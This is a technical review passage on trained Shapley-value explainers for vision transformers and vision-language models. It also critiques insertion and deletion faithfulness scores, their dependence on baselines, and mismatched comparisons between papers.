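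The researchers fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on ImageNet for classification only, and another to classify and also predict KernelSHAP labels made with 500 evaluations per image. The difference between the two sets of weights should represent the ability to explain. They then added 0.7 times this difference to a classifier for another dataset:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{target}}+0.7\,\bigl(\theta_{\text{explaining}}-\theta_{\text{plain}}\bigr)$$

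This requires no Shapley labels for the new dataset. The table gives averages over ten target datasets, ranging from car models to satellite images. The overlap score is the number of patches in both the predicted and the reference top ten, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Classifier for the new dataset | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the difference | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.076 |
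| After adding it | 0.886 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| Trained on labels for that dataset | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.328 |

An overlap of 0.279 means about 4.4 of the ten patches match. These images have only 49 patches, so two random sets of ten would share about two.

The check against reference values is weak because the reference is noisy and describes the classifier before the edit. The reference is a KernelSHAP run with 500 evaluations, and a second run of the same length had an overlap of only 0.211 with it. The transferred explainer's overlap was higher, which fits the idea that training averages out the noise in the labels.

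A control experiment raises a further doubt. The researchers shuffled the explanation maps among the ImageNet images, so that each image had another's map, and repeated the procedure. The shuffled maps still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation and 57% of the improvement in identifying the most important patch. Most of the gain in rank correlation must therefore come from a pattern that many images share, perhaps a bias toward the central patches.

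The loss rescales both the label and the prediction to mean zero and standard deviation one, so the explainer learns which patches matter more than others but not how much probability each one adds. Its outputs therefore aren't strictly Shapley values, even on ImageNet. Rescaling a noisy label also introduces some bias, as with the Banzhaf values.

### Fitting class probabilities with Salvage

Naouar and colleagues keep the separate explainer but object to the squared error. They argue that it treats probabilities as ordinary numbers and ignores the fact that they can't be negative and must sum to one across the classes. In their method, Salvage, the explainer gives each patch two scores per class: $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. For a coalition S, Salvage adds up the scores and applies a softmax to predict the probabilities of all classes:

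$$u(S)=\text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^+ +\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^-\Bigr)$$

Training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between u(S) and the surrogate's probabilities. This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The attribution for patch $i$ is $\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-$.

Salvage also changes which coalitions the explainer trains on. With random coalitions on ImageNette, enough of the object is usually visible for a confident prediction, so the explainer gets few examples in which the surrogate fails to recognize it. Salvage therefore uses the explainer's current attributions to choose patches, favoring those with high attributions in half of the coalitions and those with low attributions in the other half. Every coalition size is equally likely.

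The table shows the symmetric relevance gain, multiplied by 100, for Salvage and two earlier methods. The last dataset contains images of white blood cells.

| Method | ImageNette | Pets | MURA | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvage | 51.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT Shapley | 40.3 | 61.1 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 22.9 | 63.7 | 56.5 | 20.7 |

Salvage and ViT Shapley used the same number of coalitions per image, so Salvage's improvement required no extra surrogate evaluations. On ImageNette, the improvement came entirely from deletion, where Salvage scored 0.471 and ViT Shapley 0.584 (lower is better). Salvage's insertion score was slightly worse, at 0.984 against 0.987.

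Two further experiments tested the changes separately. Without guided sampling, the new loss did better than the squared error on ImageNette, Pets and blood cells but slightly worse on MURA. Adding guided sampling clearly helped on ImageNette and MURA, but the gain was only 0.68 points on blood cells and 0.26 on Pets.

These experiments used the version of the relevance gain that draws patches at random according to their scores. Guided sampling draws coalitions by the same rule, so the explainer was tested on the kind of images it had trained on. Guided sampling also improved the ordinary relevance gain, which is better evidence, at each stage of training the researchers checked.

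### Whether Salvage's scores are Shapley values

The expression inside Salvage's softmax can be rearranged:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^+ +\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^-=\sum_i\phi_i^-+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl(\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-\bigr)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every coalition, so Salvage fits an additive model of the logits, in which the attributions of the visible patches are added to a fixed starting point. With two classes, this is a form of logistic regression. KernelSHAP instead fits an additive model to the probabilities themselves and forces the total to be exact.

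Changing the scale is enough to change the Shapley values. In the three-patch game, the exact values on the logit scale ("dog" against everything else) are 1.99 for the head, 1.59 for the body and 0 for the lawn. The head gets 1.25 times as much credit as the body, compared with 1.33 times on the probability scale. Salvage wouldn't generally produce these logit values either, because the proof that an additive fit gives Shapley values depends on the squared error.

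With more than two classes, the softmax also leaves part of the answer undetermined. Suppose one patch adds 2 to the logit for "dog" and another adds 3, and neither affects the other classes. If the first patch instead added 5 to "dog" and 3 to every other class, all the predicted probabilities would stay the same, but the first patch would rank above the second for "dog". The loss is the same for both solutions, so which one the network learns depends on details such as its starting weights. Subtracting each patch's average over the classes would remove the ambiguity.

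Guided sampling moves the solution further from the Shapley values. Suppose the explainer has already found the exact values for the three-patch game, which are 0.4 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0 for the lawn. The sampler then never draws the head and lawn together unless the whole image is visible, because coalitions that favor high scores leave out the lawn and those that favor low scores leave out the head. Fitting KernelSHAP's additive model to these coalitions, with its usual squared error and efficiency constraint, gives 0.356 for the head, 0.358 for the body and −0.015 for the lawn, so the head no longer ranks first. Leverage SHAP also changes the sampling distribution, but it weights the errors to compensate, which Salvage does not do.

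Salvage's scores are therefore not Shapley values of the surrogate's probabilities, although they rank patches well. Naouar and colleagues didn't compare them with reference values, and the difference in units would make such a comparison hard to interpret.

An explainer that fits all the class probabilities together can also serve as a classifier, because the sum of its $\phi_i^+$ scores over the whole image gives a prediction. It correctly classified 98.9% of ImageNette test images, compared with 99.6% for the original classifier, and 93.6% of the pet photographs, compared with 95.9%.

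### Training a small side network

AutoGnothi, the method in *Gnothi Seauton*, avoids a second full-size network by freezing the classifier's weights and training a narrow network beside it. For ImageNette, the side network represents each token with 96 numbers instead of the usual 768. Each layer of the side network receives the output of the corresponding classifier layer, so it can use features the classifier has already computed.

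The training uses the same two stages and losses as ViT Shapley. The first stage trains one side network as the surrogate, and the second trains another as the explainer. Gradients pass only through the side network, which saves most of the memory. The table compares the two methods for a Base-size classifier on ImageNette, with memory measured at one image per batch.

| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
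|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters in the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Memory for training the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Parameters for prediction and explanation | 190.5 million | 88.2 million |
| Time for prediction and explanation | 95 ms | 53 ms |
| Insertion score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion score | 0.812 | 0.795 |

The savings are large, and the explanations score about equally well. The scores don't show that AutoGnothi's explanations are better. They vary so much from image to image that the difference of 0.017 in deletion has a 95% margin of error of about 0.018, if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. The paper also evaluates explanations with "the corresponding surrogate", so it may have used different value functions for the two methods.

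The method saves more memory than computation during training, because the surrogate still has to process every sampled coalition and each evaluation includes a full pass through the frozen classifier.

Two simpler designs did worse. In the first, the researchers froze the whole classifier and trained only a new explanation head on its final features, which raised the deletion score by 0.141. The side network probably does better because it can use features from every layer. In the second, they trained one shared network for prediction and explanation, with a separate head for each. Classification accuracy fell by 4% and the deletion score rose by 0.142. The two tasks often pushed the shared weights in conflicting directions.

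Freezing the classifier guarantees that its predictions stay the same, but the explanations still describe a surrogate. *Gnothi Seauton* presents a theorem as a guarantee that the small explainer can match a fully trained one. The theorem is the same error bound as ViT Shapley's, and it doesn't show that a small network can reach a low loss. The main experiments test the explanations by insertion and deletion and don't compare them with reference values.

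### One model that predicts and explains

Fan and colleagues also train prediction and explanation together, but they make the explanation part of the prediction. In their vision transformer, which has no class token, a shared head turns each patch's final token into one score per class, and the logit for a class is the sum of its patch scores. The scores therefore satisfy efficiency automatically, with the empty image assigned a value of zero.

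Any set of patch scores with the right sum would give the same prediction, so the model needs a second loss to divide the credit properly. For each training image, the network also processes a masked copy containing only the patches in a coalition S, drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution. Write $\Phi_i(x)$ for the score of patch i in the full image and $\Phi_i(x_S)$ for its score when only S is visible. For each class, the second loss is

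$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x_S)-\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first sum is the model's logit for the masked image, which serves as the coalition's value. The loss is the same as FastSHAP's, except that the model being explained provides both the values and the estimates. The method needs no surrogate, so the explanations describe the deployed model itself.

The model can lower this loss by estimating its Shapley values better or by changing its own behavior so that patches interact less. If each patch's score didn't depend on the other patches, the loss would be zero. The ordinary classification loss works against this extreme, since recognizing objects usually requires combining information from several patches.

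On ImageNet, the model classified 76.8% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the plain vision transformer, with the same number of parameters and the same computation per prediction. It was trained further from pretrained ImageNet weights, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the result differs from that of *Gnothi Seauton*, which found that joint training reduced accuracy, possibly because the earlier design had separate heads for the two tasks, while here the patch scores are the prediction.

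Fan and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. It is the average drop in the model's confidence as the most important parts of the image are removed in K steps:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl[p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here p is the model's confidence and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k removals. In the three-patch game, removing the head, body and lawn in turn gives cumulative drops of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, for an AOPC of 0.567. A higher AOPC is better, and it is nearly equal to the confidence for the full image minus the deletion score.

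The new model had an AOPC of 0.803, and ViT Shapley had 0.676. But ViT Shapley was explaining the plain vision transformer, and AOPC, like the deletion score, can't be compared directly across classifiers.

BagNet, a convolutional network in the same comparison, adds up evidence from small regions of the image. It had an AOPC of 0.794 but classified only 63.5% of images correctly. A model that treats its regions separately is easy to explain, so a high AOPC may partly reflect additive behavior. The new model is much more accurate than BagNet, but weaker interactions could still have raised its AOPC. Some methods for explaining the plain vision transformer also beat ViT Shapley, and the best scored 0.755.

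These scores don't measure how close the patch scores are to the model's exact Shapley values. Fan and colleagues cover estimation error in an appendix and base their main claims on removal scores and on how well the explanations outline objects.

The approach suits someone who is about to train or fine-tune a classifier anyway. Each training step runs the model once on the full image and once on a masked copy, and every later prediction includes its explanation without extra computation.

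### Vision-language models

Noisy labels are more attractive when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, as in models that answer questions about images. Seq2SHAP, the trained explainer in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (November 2026), adapts FastSHAP to such models. It runs KernelSHAP on a stored set of coalitions for each training example and learns from the resulting estimates, as in stochastic amortization.

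The players in this game are the words or word fragments of the question and groups of neighboring image patches. The value function measures whether a coalition moves the model toward the answer it would give without seeing the image:

$$v(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers given only the text, $p_S$ is its distribution given the players in S, and $p_\varnothing$ is its distribution given none of them. For example, a model might call a banana yellow when the photograph shows one of another color. If the word "banana" pushes the model toward that answer, the word gets a positive value, while image patches that push it toward the correct color get negative values.

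The explainer is a small transformer that takes as input the larger model's internal state from halfway through its layers. Questions vary in length, so the explainer outputs one score per token instead of a fixed number of scores. Its loss compares the direction of the estimated values with that of the labels, separately for text and image. Image tokens often outnumber text tokens and would otherwise dominate the loss. A second loss term controls the overall size of the estimated values.

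The researchers use the Shapley values to calculate a score for how much each answer relies on the text alone. This score predicted wrong answers fairly well on a benchmark of images that contradict common sense. In the pooled answers of nine models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about 84% of the time.

A fast explainer also makes it practical to calculate the score many times for the same question. The researchers searched for short instructions that lowered the score, such as a reminder to look at the image, and this corrected 113 of one model's 374 wrong answers. However, the questions were true-or-false, so any change to a wrong answer counted as a correction. The test doesn't show how many right answers the same search would have made wrong.

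Seq2SHAP's main accuracy check compares this summary score with the score from KernelSHAP runs of 1,500 evaluations. The two scores had a correlation of 0.989 on one benchmark (64 examples) and 0.991 on another (84 examples). This is weak evidence about individual patches, because the score uses only the average values of the text tokens and of the image groups, so errors among the tokens or among the groups can cancel. The efficiency correction also fixes the total, so the explainer only has to divide that total correctly between text and image to match the reference score.

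KernelSHAP with 200 evaluations had slightly higher correlations, at 0.994 and 0.996. It took 3.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.13 seconds for Seq2SHAP, so for this summary score Seq2SHAP is about 26 times faster than a sufficiently accurate sampling run, not 187 times.

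## What insertion and deletion scores show about Shapley accuracy

Salvage and AutoGnothi tested their explainers with insertion and deletion scores but did not compare them with reference Shapley values. The scores alone are not enough to establish accuracy, because a better score does not always mean a more accurate Shapley estimate. The 2022 results on ImageNette give some evidence of a link between the two. Converged KernelSHAP had a deletion score of 0.589, while the less accurate trained explainer had 0.691 (lower is better). But both methods were estimating the same Shapley values for the same surrogate, and the link is much weaker between methods with different aims.

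### Different estimates with the same score

Insertion and deletion scores use an explanation only to rank the patches. In the three-patch game with the dog's head, its body and the lawn, the exact Shapley values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Estimates of 0.69, 0.01 and 0 give the same order and therefore the same scores.

| Estimates for head, body, lawn | Squared error | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
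| 0.4, 0.3, 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.617 | 0.35 |
| 0.69, 0.01, 0 | 0.168 | 0.617 | 0.35 |
| 0.349, 0.351, 0 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.383 |

The estimates in the second row give the body almost no credit, and their squared error is about twice that of equal shares. The estimates in the third row have about a thirtieth of that error but score worse, because they reverse the order of the head and body.

With 196 patches, swapping two patches that are next to each other in the ranking changes only one coalition on each curve, so it can change each score by at most 1/196, or about 0.005. The scores therefore mainly test whether the ranking is roughly right. A roughly right ranking may be all a user needs from a heatmap. But someone who wants to know how much probability came from the patches along the border needs accurate values, which the scores don't test.

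### When another order beats the Shapley order

Even exact Shapley values need not have the best insertion score. Suppose patch A shows a dog's body, while B and C each show one of its ears. The body always adds 0.4 to the probability. The first ear adds 0.5, and the second adds nothing:

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

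The Shapley value of A is 0.4. The ears share 0.5 equally, so each gets 0.25, and the Shapley order is A, B, C. Starting with an ear gives a higher insertion score:

| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley order) | 0.583 | 0.483 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0 |

When no patches are visible, an ear is the best patch to add, because it raises the probability by 0.5 and the body raises it by only 0.4. But an ear's Shapley value also counts the orders in which the other ear came first and this one added nothing, which brings its value below the body's. Someone who chose explanations by insertion score alone would therefore prefer the wrong ranking.

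The difference between the two scores, the symmetric relevance gain, necessarily favors the Shapley order in this game because the patches interact only in pairs. With interactions among three patches, the difference can also favor a different order. Suppose A, B and C together add 0.6 when all three are visible and nothing otherwise, while a fourth patch, D, always adds 0.18. The Shapley values are 0.2 each for A, B and C, and 0.18 for D.

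| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (Shapley order) | 0.2475 | 0.2325 | 0.015 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.1875 | 0.1425 | 0.045 |

The second order has three times the symmetric relevance gain, although it puts D ahead of two patches with higher Shapley values.

Small games could show how much this matters for real vision transformers. With 16 blocks, a program can store the value of all 65,536 coalitions and then find the best possible insertion order without any more model evaluations. For each coalition S, it computes

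$$\text{best}(S)=v(S)+\max_{i\in S}\,\text{best}(S\setminus\{i\})$$

starting from the empty image. This takes about half a million additions and comparisons. The gap between the best order's score and the exact Shapley order's score is the amount that a method could gain by moving away from the Shapley values.

### Training for the scores themselves

Several recent methods optimize insertion and deletion scores directly instead of estimating Shapley values. The main difficulty is that sorting patches by attribution has no useful gradient, because a small change in one patch's attribution usually doesn't change the order and occasionally swaps two patches abruptly.

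Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, replace the sorting with a gradual version. Their explainer, AHA, gives every pixel a score. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Average the pixel scores within the cells of a grid, whose size varies from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28.
2. Compare each cell's score $a_i$ with a fixed series of evenly spaced positions $p_j$, using $-(a_i-p_j)^2$ as a measure of how well they match.
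3. Add random noise and rescale the matches until every row and column sums to one. Each entry now gives the degree to which cell i holds rank j.
4. Add up the first k ranks to get a soft mask of the k most important cells.
5. Use the mask to blend the image with a blank one, run the classifier, and adjust the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

The scores only have to rank the cells in a useful order, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that a cell changed the probability by 0.3.

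Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a Base-size vision transformer. The table shows averages over black, gray and blurred replacements. Transformer input sampling is Englebert and colleagues' token-dropping method, and metric-driven attribution searches for a good patch order separately for each image.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Seconds per image |
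|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| Transformer input sampling | 0.638 | 0.142 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| Metric-driven attribution | 0.611 | 0.156 | 0.456 | 13.645 |

The refinement steps briefly continue the training on the image being explained. Without them, AHA's difference was lower than transformer input sampling's. The same was true for a second vision transformer with 32 × 32-pixel patches, where AHA scored 0.418 without refinement and 0.482 with it, compared with 0.439 for transformer input sampling.

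Optimizing the scores can still produce useful explanations. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier. It then recognized sunglasses with the circle every time. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier at first highlighted the usual features, but refinement moved its attribution map toward the circle. The researchers call the scores "proxy measures of explanation quality" and list their sensitivity to the replacement image as a limitation.

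*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses a simpler objective. The insertion score is the predicted class's probability averaged over every number k of visible pixels, so an explainer can train on a few random values of k at a time. The paper's method, Ra-NEM, adds random noise to the pixel scores, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the scores to raise the predicted class's probability.

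On a vision transformer, Ra-NEM's insertion score was 0.506 higher than its deletion score. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had the second-largest difference, 0.456. The difference for Grad-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients, was 0.362. Its approximation is rough, so this result doesn't show how well accurate Shapley values would have scored. Møller and colleagues state that Ra-NEM's values give only the order of the features, not the size of their effects.

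They also prove that maximizing the insertion score finds the best set of every size, but only if each best set contains all the smaller best sets, a condition they call "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". The four-patch game above does not meet this condition, because its best single patch is D but its best three are A, B and C. A ranking that starts with D cannot have A, B and C as its first three.

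In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by searching for good sets of regions before building a ranking. The usual greedy search divides an image into 64 regions and adds whichever region helps most at each step, trying 2,080 sets in total. If a region helps only in combination with others, the search can add it too late. Their method, TRACE, samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. Greedy search then completes the ranking from the best set found.

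On images that a Large-size CLIP vision transformer classified correctly, TRACE raised the insertion score of greedy search from 0.843 to 0.868. On a convolutional version of CLIP, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685, but deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072, so the difference between the scores fell slightly. TRACE chooses its sets by how well they support the prediction when everything else is hidden, which is what insertion measures.

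None of these three methods is designed to estimate Shapley values, so their high scores are not evidence of Shapley accuracy. A trained Shapley explainer could score worse than all three on insertion and deletion and still be the only one of the four whose outputs estimate changes in probability.

### High scores through a different computation

A high insertion score can also come from parts of the network that played little role in the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. For each image, they optimized five soft pixel masks so that the network would recognize the class with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image replaced. They averaged the masks to rank the pixels.

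On DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, these rankings had an insertion score of 0.844, compared with 0.596 for the best existing method tested. But when the researchers gave the optimizer a black image and a target class, it made the transformer predict that class 99.5% of the time. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimizer must have created the evidence through the masking.

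Masking images by the optimized rankings also changed the model's internal activations more than masking by existing methods' rankings. Zhang and McMillan measured the cosine similarity between the last attention layer's outputs on the masked and complete images (1 means the two vectors point in the same direction). The similarity was 0.826 for the optimized rankings and about 0.86 to 0.87 for existing methods.

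To limit rerouting, a constrained version of the method blocked any part of an optimization step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the complete image. The black-image test then succeeded only 0.1% of the time, and the cosine similarity rose to 0.918. The insertion score fell to 0.609, still slightly above that of the best existing method, so most of the unconstrained method's lead had depended on changes that the constraint prevented.

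A more direct test of rerouting gave clear results on convolutional networks but not on the transformer. The researchers found the internal channels that supported the original prediction, switched them off and measured insertion again. On two convolutional networks, the unconstrained rankings kept 79% and 82% of their insertion scores, while the other reported methods kept 36% to 46%. On DeiT-Small, where the researchers removed supporting tokens instead, the unconstrained rankings kept 45%, but two ordinary attribution methods kept 46% and 47%. The evidence for rerouting in transformers therefore comes mainly from the black-image test and the activations.

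Zhang and McMillan also acknowledge that masking an image always changes the model's internal activations to some extent, and that their measures include no threshold for how much change is too much. They recommend reporting an internal check alongside the insertion score.

The risk is probably smaller for a method that ranks 196 patches, because a mask that shows or hides large squares can't form the fine patterns that a soft mask over about 50,000 pixels can. KernelSHAP also draws its coalitions at random instead of searching for ones that give a high probability. But its value function can still include the model's strange responses to masked images.

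### Dependence on the baseline

Picard and colleagues tested how much insertion and deletion rankings of attribution methods depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the removed parts of the image. They scored 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer with 16 × 16-pixel patches, using nine baselines drawn from a list that included black, average colors, random noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed so much between baselines that the researchers consider them unreliable. The insertion rankings were more stable, but less stable than those for the convolutional network ResNet-50.

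Unfortunately, insertion is stable on ResNet-50 because it favors methods that quickly make the image look normal again, whichever baseline is used. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, and about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data, measured by their distance from training images in the network's features.

Picard and colleagues show that the best order can change with the baseline even for a linear model, whose output is a sum of weights times feature values. If removal sets a feature to zero, the best order depends on each weight times its feature's value, $w_ix_i$. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the feature's value was, so the best order depends on the weights alone.

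For example, a linear model might have two features with weights 3 and 1, both with a value of 0.5. With zeros as the baseline, their Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. If the baseline instead adds noise of 0.5 to each feature, they are −1.5 and −0.5, because restoring the original value removes the increase from the noise. This reverses the order of the features, and each order gives the best insertion and deletion scores for its own baseline. A Shapley estimate can therefore be exact for one baseline and still score badly with another.

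The baseline also affects the size of the scores. When Møller and colleagues explained a convolutional network, the difference between Ra-NEM's insertion and deletion scores was 0.466 with a baseline of zeros and 0.261 with a blurred baseline. But a change in the scores doesn't always change which method scores best. Ra-NEM stayed ahead of the two other methods in that test with all three baselines they tried.

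Picard and colleagues propose optimizing a baseline image for each model so that the features just before the final layer are close to zero. This baseline removed information from the image while staying closer to the training data than the standard baselines did. A surrogate with attention masking has a similar purpose. All nine baselines in the transformer test changed pixels, so the results don't show how stable rankings are with a surrogate.

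### Using one surrogate for training and scoring

Covert and colleagues justify scoring with ViT Shapley's own surrogate by calling the fine-tuned model "the closest approximation to properly removing information from the model". Scoring with the original classifier would add missingness bias, especially in the second half of the deletion curve, where most of the image is missing.

This defense is good for measuring how well an explainer estimates Shapley values. The surrogate's value function defines those values, so scoring them with another function would also penalize differences between the two functions. Using the surrogate to compare ViT Shapley with gradients or attention is harder to justify because those methods, unlike ViT Shapley, are not trained on the surrogate's outputs.

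Two checks suggest that this advantage doesn't explain ViT Shapley's lead on ImageNette. ViT Shapley's ranking still caused the fastest drop in accuracy when a separately trained classifier replaced the surrogate. The main results also held for a classifier that was trained with random masking from the start and so needed no surrogate. But the check with the separate classifier measured accuracy, which changes only when the top class changes, so it doesn't show how much of ViT Shapley's lead in the probability-based scores would remain.

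### The 0.294 comparison

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) compares scores from different datasets, which makes ViT Shapley appear clearly worse than the paper's own method, BiCAM. BiCAM combines attention weights and gradients to mark patches that count for or against a class, and it scores 0.382 on the full ImageNet dataset. The paper leaves ViT Shapley out of its table of faithfulness scores because "it achieves only 0.294 on the 10-class ImageNette".

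The figure of 0.294 is ViT Shapley's 2022 insertion score minus its deletion score (0.985 − 0.691). Su and Luo define faithfulness in nearly the same way. They remove patches from least to most important, which is insertion in reverse, then from most to least important, and subtract the area under the second curve from the area under the first.

The formula is the same, but the test is not. The 2022 scores come from ten classes and a surrogate with attention masking. Su and Luo used 1,000 classes and set the removed patches to zero. They also describe their curves as showing accuracy, while Covert and colleagues used the probability of the class. Two other methods appear in both papers, which makes it possible to see how much the setup matters:

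| Method | 2022 test on ImageNette | BiCAM test on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.294 | no score |
| BiCAM | no score | 0.382 |
| LRP | 0.188 | 0.340 |
| Attention rollout | 0.058 | 0.269 |

Scores from the two tests can't be compared directly, because LRP scored 1.8 times as high in the second test as in the first, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, scored 4.6 times as high. ViT Shapley's 0.294 was the best result in its own test, more than 1.5 times LRP's score. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that BiCAM ranks patches better than ViT Shapley.

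Scores can differ widely even on the same dataset. In Naouar and colleagues' results, which use a newer pretrained transformer, ViT Shapley has a difference of 0.403 on ImageNette.

Su and Luo have a practical reason for the omission. ViT Shapley needs a new explainer for each dataset, and they say it could not scale to 1,000 classes. But BiCAM needs no training, so they could have run it on ImageNette with the original surrogate and compared it with ViT Shapley there. That test would still compare only rankings, because BiCAM doesn't estimate Shapley values.

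### What a sound evaluation would report

A paper that claims accurate Shapley values should measure their error directly on at least a small set of images, by running KernelSHAP for a long time on each image as a reference and reporting both the L2 distance and the correlations between the estimates and the reference values. The paper should also give the length of the reference runs and an estimate of their remaining error.

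The same reference values should then also be scored on insertion and deletion, using the same surrogate and images as the explainer, to provide a benchmark for the explainer's scores. If a new explainer had a deletion score of 0.5 on the images where converged KernelSHAP scored 0.589, that would not be evidence that it estimates the Shapley values better than KernelSHAP. More likely, its ranking of the patches would simply give a lower deletion score than the Shapley ranking does.

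Comparisons with other kinds of explanation need several baselines. A reasonable choice would be the surrogate with attention masking, the original classifier with tokens dropped, and the original classifier with blurred patches. The results for each should appear separately, because an average can hide changes in how the methods rank. With three baselines, scoring one method on 1,000 images takes about 1.2 million evaluations, which is about 4% of the number of coalitions ViT Shapley sampled during training on ImageNette.

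Each table should also name the classifier and dataset and include a random order and at least one familiar method. In the BiCAM case, the scores for LRP and attention rollout showed the difference between the two tests. The black-image test is also useful for a method that optimizes the scores directly, because it can expose an optimizer that creates its own evidence.
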